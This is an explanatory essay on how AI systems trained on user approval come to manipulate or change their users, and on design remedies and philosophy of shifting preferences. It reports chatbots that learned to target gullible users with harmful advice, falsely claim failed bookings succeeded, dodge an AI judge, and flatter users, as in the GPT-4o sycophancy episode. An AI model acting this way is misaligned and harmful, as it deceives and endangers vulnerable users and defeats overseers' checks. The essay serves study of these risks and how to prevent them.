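Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users who talk. They wanted to know what happens if a developer trains a chatbot on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which cost nothing to collect, in addition to ratings from paid annotators. They set up four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings written by another language model:

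| Conversation | What the user wants | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | A ticket, although the booking tool returns an error | Claim that the booking worked, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice on an action | Guidance on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
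| Political questions | An opinion on a political issue | Agree, however extreme the user's view |

Training repeated the following steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a new batch of simulated users.
2. A language model that plays the user rates each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A training algorithm called KTO makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely.

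The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. At first it almost always behaved well, with exceptions in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as the ratings rose. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most people who ask a therapist about their gambling would not give a thumbs-up for encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore distinguished "gameable" therapy users, who would reward such encouragement, from the rest. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and the gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or relied on it too much. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else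 appropriate advice.

Telling the chatbot who is gullible might make this too easy, so Williams and colleagues also tried versions without that information, with equal numbers of both kinds of user. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to give bad advice to people who liked red, and learned it faster than when it was told who was gullible. In another version the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to tell the users apart as they talked. It gave harmful answers to 75% of gameable users and, by mistake, to 20% of the others.

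The colour experiment is the study's best evidence of selection. A chatbot would have no reason to treat fans of red badly after training on ordinary text alone, so it must have learned this from the ratings. The study also passes the payoff test, since the ratings rose during training. It passes the influence test mainly because it shows that chatbots exploit weaknesses. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because most of their simulated users keep the same standards throughout. None of them comes to love something they once dreaded, as Bob came to love conspiracy theories. The advice conversations come closest to this, because users who take the harmful action then enjoy it and give higher ratings, but Williams and colleagues admit that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

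Training over as many as ten turns did not increase harmful behaviour much compared with one or two turns, so the experiments don't confirm that influence gets worse with longer horizons. The researchers attribute this result to unstable training and expect better methods to make the problem worse.

### Why safety training and model judges did not solve it

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. When 2% of users were gameable, the harmful chatbot scored the same as the original even without the safety data, because the tests included no users of the kind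 it had learned to target.

They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had worked, but the chatbot learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The judge often missed this, although it could see that the booking had failed and had been told that the user couldn't see this.

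In therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to give harmful answers even though the judge identified most of them. It had trained on borderline answers that the judge let through, and what it learned from them generalised to more harmful ones.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write down its reasons before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it wrote a plan to tell a man three days off methamphetamine that a small dose would help him keep his job, partly because agreeing with him would keep him coming back. These written reasons are uncertain evidence of intent, because the instructions pressed the chatbot hard to explain its motives and earlier research had found that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The colour experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's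 explanations of itself.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained competing language models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales experiment, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. On simulated social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation. These results suggest that the pattern extends beyond one set of prompts, although the audiences were again language models.

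### What simulated users can't show

In all of these simulations, the researchers decided in advance how the users would respond. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the chatbot can find gameable users even if real people behave like them only a small part of the time. That is a fair answer if some people reliably reward bad advice and leave clues about who they are, but a simulation can't establish that real people do either.

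Simulated users may also be too easy to please, as the simulated customers were in the study by Zhou and colleagues. A chatbot trained with them could therefore learn tricks that fail on real customers. A developer might reward completed tasks instead of high ratings, but in the same study, automatic scores for completing tasks had almost no relation to how good people thought the service was.

More realistic simulators are becoming available. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on records of real conversations and had them produce a private reaction and a rating after each turn. Chatbots trained on these ratings did as well as chatbots trained on the verdicts of a separate judge, using less than half the compute, so developers have a financial reason to train on simulated approval. The same simulators would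 allow a better version of Williams and colleagues' experiment, if the records contain enough people who approve of bad advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

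This behaviour is usually called "sycophancy". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit the quirks of the people who judge it without improving its answers.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The small number of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI's own tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

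This case largely meets the payoff test, because users liked the version that flattered them and their approval was part of the reward. Selection is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Retraining the update without the thumbs data would have shown how much the feedback mattered, but OpenAI did not report such a comparison. It also did not report how the flattery affected people, so the case passes the influence test only in the sense that the model exploited users' liking for agreement.

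OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that people later regret. But an agent that aims at satisfaction months ahead also has more to gain from lasting changes in what satisfies people, as with the recommender that looks a year ahead and sends political content.

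Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. They say that one company's training for engagement could have produced the behaviour. This is a reason to investigate, but with only a handful of cases, we can't separate the effect of training from that of the kind of people these platforms attract.

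### Experiments and records with real people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closest to passing all three tests with real people. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, asking people with limited time to judge whether the answers were right. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. The comparison ties this effect to the training, which rewarded approval. However, the judges were evaluators rather than users with something at stake, and the study measured mistakes about single answers, not changes in what people want.

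Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading models approved of what users had done 50% more often than people did. They then had about 1,600 people read responses from, or talk to, a sycophantic or less sycophantic model about personal conflicts. Those who got the sycophantic version became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. This is strong evidence of influence. It also shows that training on such ratings would reward sycophancy, but not that the eleven models became sycophantic this way.

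In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used another language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates for topics such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reward it for responses with that potential. But conversation records seldom show what users went on to do, and these records don't show which part of training produced the answers.

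Other researchers measure influence more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, in which people's decisions had real stakes. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. A developer needs both measures, since a model might try to manipulate people often but without success, or change their minds with good arguments. To test selection as well, such an experiment would have to compare differently trained versions of a model.

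### Evidence that feeds change people less than feared

Large experiments on social media give some reason to doubt that recommenders change their users much. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the usual feeds did raise engagement, but switching feeds had no significant effect on political polarisation.

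A later experiment on X complicates this result. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Germain Gauthier and colleagues switched some users from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm for seven weeks, and others the opposite way. Users switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, though they did not become more hostile to the other side. Users switched to the chronological feed did not move back. This may be because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, whose posts they still saw without it. If so, an experiment that switches off a feed people have used for years, as Guess and colleagues' did, could miss a change that had already happened.

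Neither experiment tests selection. X's algorithm might change people's opinions only as a side effect of showing them posts they click on. Both experiments also report averages over many users, and the average would barely change if a feed had a large effect on only 2% of them.

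## Can the incentive to influence the user be removed by design?

Judging by the remedies researchers have proposed, design can remove the incentive only partly. A designer can change an agent's objective so that it gains nothing by changing its user, and in simulations users change less when the agent is designed this way. But the agent may still change them by accident. Most of these remedies also need an estimate of how the user would have developed without the agent, which is hard to get once people use the agent every day.

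### Scoring the agent with a fixed model of the user

The article recommender sends politics all year because the reader's later ratings count towards its score. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the original user would make. The recommender's posts still affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect its reward, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has an incentive to send posts the original user would like.

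For the article recommender, this means scoring every article by the rating the reader would have given it in January. A year of politics is then worth 5 × 365 = 1,825 points and a year of science is worth 6 × 365 = 2,190, so the program sends science.

The model must leave out the effect of anything the user has read since. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only post on offer. Designers more often fit a user model to records of past behaviour, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains why that can fail to remove the incentive to influence the user.

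Suppose the records come from readers who each received forty politics articles, and their ratings for politics rose from 5 to 8.9, averaging 6.95. A model that learns one rating per topic will predict 6.95 for politics and 6 for science. The program will therefore send politics to a new reader who prefers science, starting on the first morning.

Kenton and colleagues test for goal-directed influence by asking whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. This program passes the test. If politics articles had not changed the earlier readers, the model would have learned a rating of 5, and the program would send science. It has therefore adapted to how people are influenced, although the causal diagram has no path from the posts through the reader's later opinions to the reward.

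To show the hidden connection, Kenton and colleagues add a node to the diagram for the rule that produces each variable. The rule for how opinions change then affects the rule for predicting clicks, which affects the agent's policy. They conclude that the simpler diagram is reliable only if none of these rules, except the agent's policy, depends on another. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, and the later one says the earlier one was probably written with a safer kind of user model in mind. But a service with regular readers has few records of people who have seen only one article.

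Even a perfect model of the original user can cause problems. Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer builds the model, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he ever recovers. They call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the model later may not help, because Bob would still say he wants conspiracy theories.

A fixed model can also give the agent a reason to change its user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he then rates every step at −10. The assistant gains nothing from his change of heart, but it can't fulfil his ambition without causing that change.

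### Ignoring an effect instead of preventing it

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the idea of a fixed user into a general method. The paper calls part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. A designer who can't say what a user should believe can still try to give the agent no reason to change those beliefs.

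Let a be the action that the agent is considering, ā a default action, and Z the delicate state, such as the reader's tastes. An ordinary agent maximises its expected utility after a, including whatever it gains because a changes Z. An agent with a path-specific objective instead maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z_ā)

This is the utility that a would bring if Z developed as it would have after ā, while everything else responded to a. The agent therefore evaluates a situation that may never occur, in which the reader receives a month of politics but has the tastes of someone who received the default. The calculation excludes any extra points from her new tastes.

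The designer must estimate Z_ā. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to do this by simulating a trustworthy default policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or hold the state at its present value, as with a fixed user model.

In the main example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path takes too long and earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. An ordinary agent does this and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it sees no benefit in barging and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

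The agent has no reason to push the person, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then deliberately takes the short path. They therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that accidental effects be unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet.

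A reader's tastes are probably not stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender, treating the users' interests as the delicate state. Those interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and at most 15% more training time. They still drifted, because even random recommendations changed them, and an accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows people the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment, reduced the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

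The article recommender could have the same problem. If the reader had rated politics 6.5 in January, a program with a path-specific objective would have sent her politics articles every day because she already preferred them, and her taste for politics would have grown just as fast. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which the content that most interests a user, given her current beliefs, would also radicalise her.

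A designer could try to prevent influence instead of ignoring it. One objective that Carroll and colleagues consider allows only policies under which the user changes exactly as she would have if the agent had done nothing. This also rules out side effects, but in most of their examples the only optimal policy is then to do nothing, and the English tutor would be prevented from teaching any English.

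Path-specific objectives are hard to measure, too. Suppose yesterday's article taught the reader something about elections. This may raise her rating of today's article directly, by making it easier to follow, and indirectly, by giving her a taste for politics. The objective should count only the direct effect. To calculate it, the designer needs a reader who has learned about elections but whose tastes have developed as if she hadn't, and no such reader exists. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify such effects over more than one time step, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions.

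### Penalising shifts in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers predict how a recommender will change people before they release it, and penalise changes that they have no reason to trust. As a standard of comparison they use "natural" shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a user who could see and consider everything available. As a rough substitute, they ask how preferences would change under a recommender that shows items at random. They estimate this from ordinary records:

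1. They collect records of what users saw and what they chose.
2. They train a neural network to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. A Boltzmann model turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and training improves the match with the real choices.
3. They use the network to simulate users of a new recommender. Each simulated choice becomes part of the user's history and so affects the next estimate of her preferences.
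4. They run this simulation with the random recommender to get the natural shifts.

The new recommender then maximises, over all steps, the expected value of

r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜ^random)

Each term gives the value of the item the user chose at step t. The first uses her preferences at that step, the second her initial preferences, and the third the preferences she would have had by then under the random recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the recommender loses by recommending items that she likes only with her changed preferences.

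Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by steering people towards those preferences. The table gives the total value of the chosen items when the recommender trained on the simulated users directly:

| Recommender | By the user's preferences at each step | By her initial preferences | By her natural preferences |
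| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but the items its users chose had no value to them when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely corrected this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company might disagree.

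They also trained far-sighted recommenders on the learned user model, as a real designer would have to. With the penalty, the three values were 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43, almost as good as before. The learned model overestimated how good the recommenders without a penalty were, but still ranked them below the penalised ones. This is encouraging, although real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways, and the method still assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices.

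The penalty can fail if the random recommender changes the user in the same direction. The article recommender shows this when both weights are 1 and the random program sends politics half the time:

| | By the reader's tastes each day | By her January tastes | By her tastes under random articles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics every day | 3,203 | 1,825 | about 3,120 | about 8,150 |
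| Science every day | 2,190 | 2,190 | 2,190 | 6,570 |

The program still sends the reader politics, because random articles would also have given her a taste for it. If the designer drops the third term, politics still scores higher than science, by 5,028 to 4,380. Science scores higher only if her January tastes have a weight above about 2.8, and the designer can't work out from her behaviour what the weight should be.

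### Shorter horizons

Shortening the horizon may be the simplest remedy. A program with a horizon of one day, for example, never sends politics to the January reader. But Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify three ways in which the horizon affects influence, and one of them works against this remedy.

A shorter horizon limits what the agent can do to a person. If teaching or manipulating someone takes twenty steps, an agent that trains on ten-step episodes can't carry out the plan and so can't discover it.

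It can also mean that influencing the user lowers the agent's total reward, because the agent may not have time to recover the reward it gives up at the start. Recovering it takes three steps with Bob and more than 21 days with the reader who prefers science.

But an agent with a short horizon also ignores the later losses its influence causes. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets more engagement today but makes the user distrust the recommendations afterwards. Suppose a reader who trusts the program rates clickbait 8 and ordinary news 6, but a single piece of clickbait destroys her trust. From then on she rates clickbait 4 and ordinary news 3.

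With a horizon of one day, the program always sends clickbait, since 8 is more than 6 and 4 is more than 3. Over ten days it earns 8 + 9 × 4 = 44 points. With a horizon of two days, it sends news today, because news today and clickbait tomorrow would earn 6 + 8 = 14, while clickbait on both days would earn 8 + 4 = 12. If it plans again each morning with the same horizon, it keeps postponing the clickbait and earns 60 points in ten days. The longer horizon has removed the harmful influence, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

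| Horizon | Sends clickbait to the trusting reader? | Sends politics to the reader who prefers science? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | Yes | No |
| 7 days | No | No |
| 365 days | No, except on the last day if the program stops then | Yes |

A one-week horizon avoids both problems here, but we know this only because we invented the numbers. A designer would need to know how soon the benefits and harms of each kind of influence appear, since another kind might bring benefits within a week and cause harm after a year.

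It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted at all, as Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training.

### One reply at a time

For a chatbot, a one-step horizon usually means a single reply, which is long enough to influence someone. In the usual method of training language models, people judge a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues note that the model can therefore gain by winning them over within the reply, for instance by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This fits the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which one or two turns were enough for chatbots to learn harmful behaviour.

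*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps the short horizon but uses a reward that is meant to account for later consequences. In state s, the agent chooses the action a that maximises only the immediate reward, r(s, a). This reward expresses approval based on what the action is likely to lead to. It must not depend on what actually happens afterwards, because that would give the agent a reason to arrange the outcome.

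The article recommender would then get its points each morning from an overseer who judges whether the day's article is a good choice for the reader in the long run. The reader's own ratings, that evening and later, would not affect those points. The recommender could not gain points from a taste for politics that the overseer had failed to foresee. But it would still send political articles if the overseer foresaw the change in the reader's taste and approved of it.

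With this method, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on who gives the approval. If the user gives it after reading the reply, the agent still has an incentive to flatter them. If someone else gives it, that person has to predict how the reply will affect a user they don't know. *MONA* acknowledges that very long or consequential single steps are very hard to evaluate.

The method is meant to stop agents from earning high reward through unwanted multi-step plans, which is not quite the same problem as influence on users. A good test would be to repeat Williams and colleagues' colour experiment with an overseer's approval in place of the simulated users' ratings, and check whether the chatbot still learned to give bad advice to people who like red.

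### What counts as doing nothing?

Path-specific objectives and preference-shift penalties both require a baseline, just as the definition of an influence incentive requires an inaction policy. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence when that policy is especially hard to define.

One such case is a system that people already use every day. Suppose the article recommender has sent politics for six weeks when its designer decides to fix it. The reader now rates politics 9 and science 6. The designer could try several baselines:

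| Baseline | What the program does next | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her tastes today | Sends politics | Preserves the change that the designer wanted to avoid |
| Her tastes in January | Sends science | She now prefers politics by 3 points |
| Her tastes under random articles | Depends on what the random program would send | Random articles also change her |
| Her tastes with the program switched off | Depends on what she would read instead | Another program may choose it |

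Switching the program off for a while would not necessarily show the designer what the user would have been like without it, because its effects may persist, as the algorithm's effects seem to have done in the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues.

Past records may not help much either, because they show people who were already using some version of the system. In simulations, Carroll and colleagues could estimate the effect of a random recommender without records of any user who had one from the start, but they expect the method to work on real data only if the records cover many different recommenders. A service that has always shown everyone the most engaging items has little evidence of what its users would be like if it had shown them something else.

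For a chatbot, even the default action is unclear. If a user asks whether to leave her husband, the chatbot could refuse to answer, list some considerations or suggest that she talk to a friend, and any of these responses might affect what she does. A designer who chooses one of them as the default is deciding not to count its effects on her as influence.

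## Which preferences should count when the agent can change them?

A designer who picks a baseline for the article recommender also decides whether the reader's January preferences or her December preferences take priority. Philosophers studied the same conflict in people making decisions for themselves long before recommenders existed.

### Wishes that a person has lost

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Now that he is older and the wish has gone, most people would say he has no reason to write poems. But most people also think he should allow for desires he doesn't have yet, for instance by saving for his old age. If desires count whenever in his life he has them, his earlier wish to be a poet should count too, but if only present desires count, it is hard to explain why he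 shouldn't spend his retirement savings now.

One objection is that he may have lost the wish because he decided that poetry wasn't worth a whole life. The old wish would then carry no weight because he thinks it was mistaken, not because it is old. People do honour some past wishes, such as those in a will. Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. Decades later he asks her to revoke it.

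Carroll and colleagues put an AI assistant in the wife's position. A user named Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what a person can get, like those of the fox who decides that the grapes out of its reach are sour. These preferences form without the person's control, whereas someone can also try deliberately to want less. Elster argues that satisfying adaptive preferences is poor evidence that someone is well off. A reader who has seen nothing but politics for a year may be content with it only because she has stopped thinking about anything else.

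Everyone adapts their preferences to their circumstances. A pianist who injures a hand and comes to love teaching isn't obviously deceiving herself. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that such preferences can be rational and worth pursuing if the person endorses them. This test works less well when an agent can also influence what the person endorses.

### Choosing to become somebody else

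L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that people can't evaluate beforehand. Someone who has never had a child doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. Under standard decision theory, she should weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Paul argues that she can't assign those values, and that any she did assign might change once she became a parent. Paul suggests she could instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

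The usual objection to Paul's argument is that people can be uncertain about their values just as they can about anything else. A woman deciding whether to have a child could talk to parents who resemble her and assign a probability to each way she might react. Paul worries that she would then be deciding by other people's statistics rather than her own view of her life. An agent with a million users has plenty of statistics, so it may predict her reaction better than she can. But it still has to choose whether to judge parenthood by the values she holds before having a child or those she would hold afterwards.

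Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a way to combine the two. A "self" here is the person as she is at one time, with the preferences she has then. Pettigrew's proposal is to choose whatever has the highest weighted average value over past, present and future selves:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

January's reader values a politics article at 5 and a science article at 6, while December's reader values them at 9 and 6. If December's reader has weight w and January's has weight 1 − w, the politics article is worth 5 + 4w, more than the science article when w is above 0.25.

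Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose the weights well across many decisions, because reassessing them at each decision can make plans inconsistent. Suppose the program always gives the present reader a weight of 0.8. In January it plans to cover an election for six weeks and then return to science, since politics after the election is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8. Six weeks later the present reader is the one who rates politics 9, so politics is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 and the program drops its plan.

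They also question whether a person's weights are separate from her preferences. An AI system can turn ordinary Bob into a conspiracy theorist. When ordinary Bob says how much he dreads this, he may already be taking into account how little he wants the conspiracy theorist's happiness to count.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) argues that it can be rational to change one's values on purpose. A student may take a music class because she senses that she is missing something in classical music, though she can't yet give a music lover's reasons for listening. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value she hopes to grasp fully later. But a recruit to a cult may also feel that he is missing something, and an outsider needs a view about music and cults to decide which of them has partly grasped a real value. Many changes also involve no aspiration,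 such as that of the reader who came to like politics without setting out to.

### When the user's selves disagree

These philosophers mostly have in mind a person who chooses for herself. Carroll and colleagues ask what an agent should do when its actions determine which of a user's possible selves will exist. Their dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) has a separate reward function for each cognitive state the user could reach. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under all of these functions. Bob's case is ambiguous because ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants it always to show them.

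Adding up a user's ratings can go wrong even when her selves agree. Suppose a music program can play a jingle that leaves the listener cheerful until the next song. The numbers below come from an abstract example by Carroll and colleagues:

| The listener's mood | Rating without the jingle | Rating with the jingle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5 | 0 |
| Cheerful | 25 | 20 |

She dislikes the jingle in both moods, so never playing it is best under both reward functions. But a program that maximises her total ratings over ten songs will play it before each of the first nine. This earns it 185 points (0 + 8 × 20 + 25), compared with only 50 if it never plays the jingle. One could reply that she is better off cheerful. Carroll and colleagues admit that agreement among her selves may not settle the question, but they would respect a judgement that she makes in every mood.

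### Eight objectives and a reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to settle whose evaluation counts, two of which they propose themselves: the constrained objective and ParetoUD.

| Objective | What the agent aims for | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The highest total when the user judges each step at the time | The agent gains by making the user easier to please |
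| Final reward | The highest total when the user judges every step at the end | What the user wanted earlier counts for nothing, so the agent gains by winning her over |
| Initial reward | The highest total by the user's starting preferences | It can lock those preferences in, or make her miserable in pursuit of them |
| Natural-shift reward | The highest total by the preferences she would have had if the agent had done nothing | It gives no credit for helping her improve on those preferences, and can still reward harmful influence |
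| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward that leaves her development unchanged | Often the agent can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The highest reward at the present step | Some influence pays at once, and the agent is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The highest total by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can change the user into someone who rejects it |
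| ParetoUD | A policy that no self ranks below inaction, with no further gain possible for one self except at another's expense | Often the agent can only do nothing |

Several of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Training a chatbot on people's judgments of finished replies is closest to final reward. An agent maximizing final reward would convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, because converted Bob values the exposure at 100, while ordinary Bob values being left alone at only 10.

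An example of a privileged reward is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky meant it for humanity, but one can apply it to a single user. The designer has to guess what she would want in that state, because nobody can put her in it and ask.

The objectives also differ on Derek, the would-be poet in Carroll and colleagues' example, who would rate each step as a poet at −10. He wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, but does nothing about it until his assistant motivates him. To complete the example, suppose ambitious Derek values each step as a poet at 10, both Dereks value any other step at 0, and the assistant can keep him writing for ten steps.

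| Who judges | Ten steps as a poet | Left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious Derek | 100 | 0 |
| Derek the poet | −100 | 0 |

Under the natural-shift objective, the assistant keeps Derek writing, as it does under initial reward, because he would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone. Under the final-reward objective, the assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. His ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on ten steps he hated. The harm has no limit, since the example works equally well if he rates each step at −1,000.

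Under real-time reward, the agent converts Bob but leaves Derek alone. Initial reward protects ordinary Bob but makes Derek miserable. A designer who tested an objective on only one of these men could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

Carroll and colleagues count making Derek a poet as undesirable, though they present this as their own judgement. This can be disputed, because Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. Someone who cares more about achievement than contentment could say that the assistant did what he asked and that he had accepted being miserable. If he had known exactly how much he would hate being a poet, the case for leaving him alone would be weaker still.

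### Giving every self a veto

Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing how they judge, and proposed requiring that people approve of the nudge both before and after it.

ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's condition to all the selves a user could become. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if for every reachable cognitive state θ

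(expected total of R_θ under π) ≥ (expected total of R_θ under inaction)

The agent chooses a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. Each self compares policies only by its own standards, so the designer doesn't need to put all the selves' preferences on a common scale.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The agent can persuade Taylor to do either. Whichever career Taylor takes up, Taylor will then prefer it to the other, so the model is normatively ambiguous, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the agent to encourage either career, but gives no reason to choose one over the other.

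Such agreement is rare, and a single objection blocks a policy. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, so she can veto nudges that she would be grateful for when she has more energy. For the article recommender, suppose that inaction means a coin toss between science and politics each morning, and let p be the share of politics that the program sends. January's reader values the program's mix at 6 − p per day and the coin toss at 5.5, so she accepts only a p of 0.5 or less. December's reader values the mix at 6 + 3p and the coin toss at 7.5, so she accepts only a p of 0.5 or more. Both accept only p = 0.5, so the program can send only the even mix that the coin toss would produce on average.

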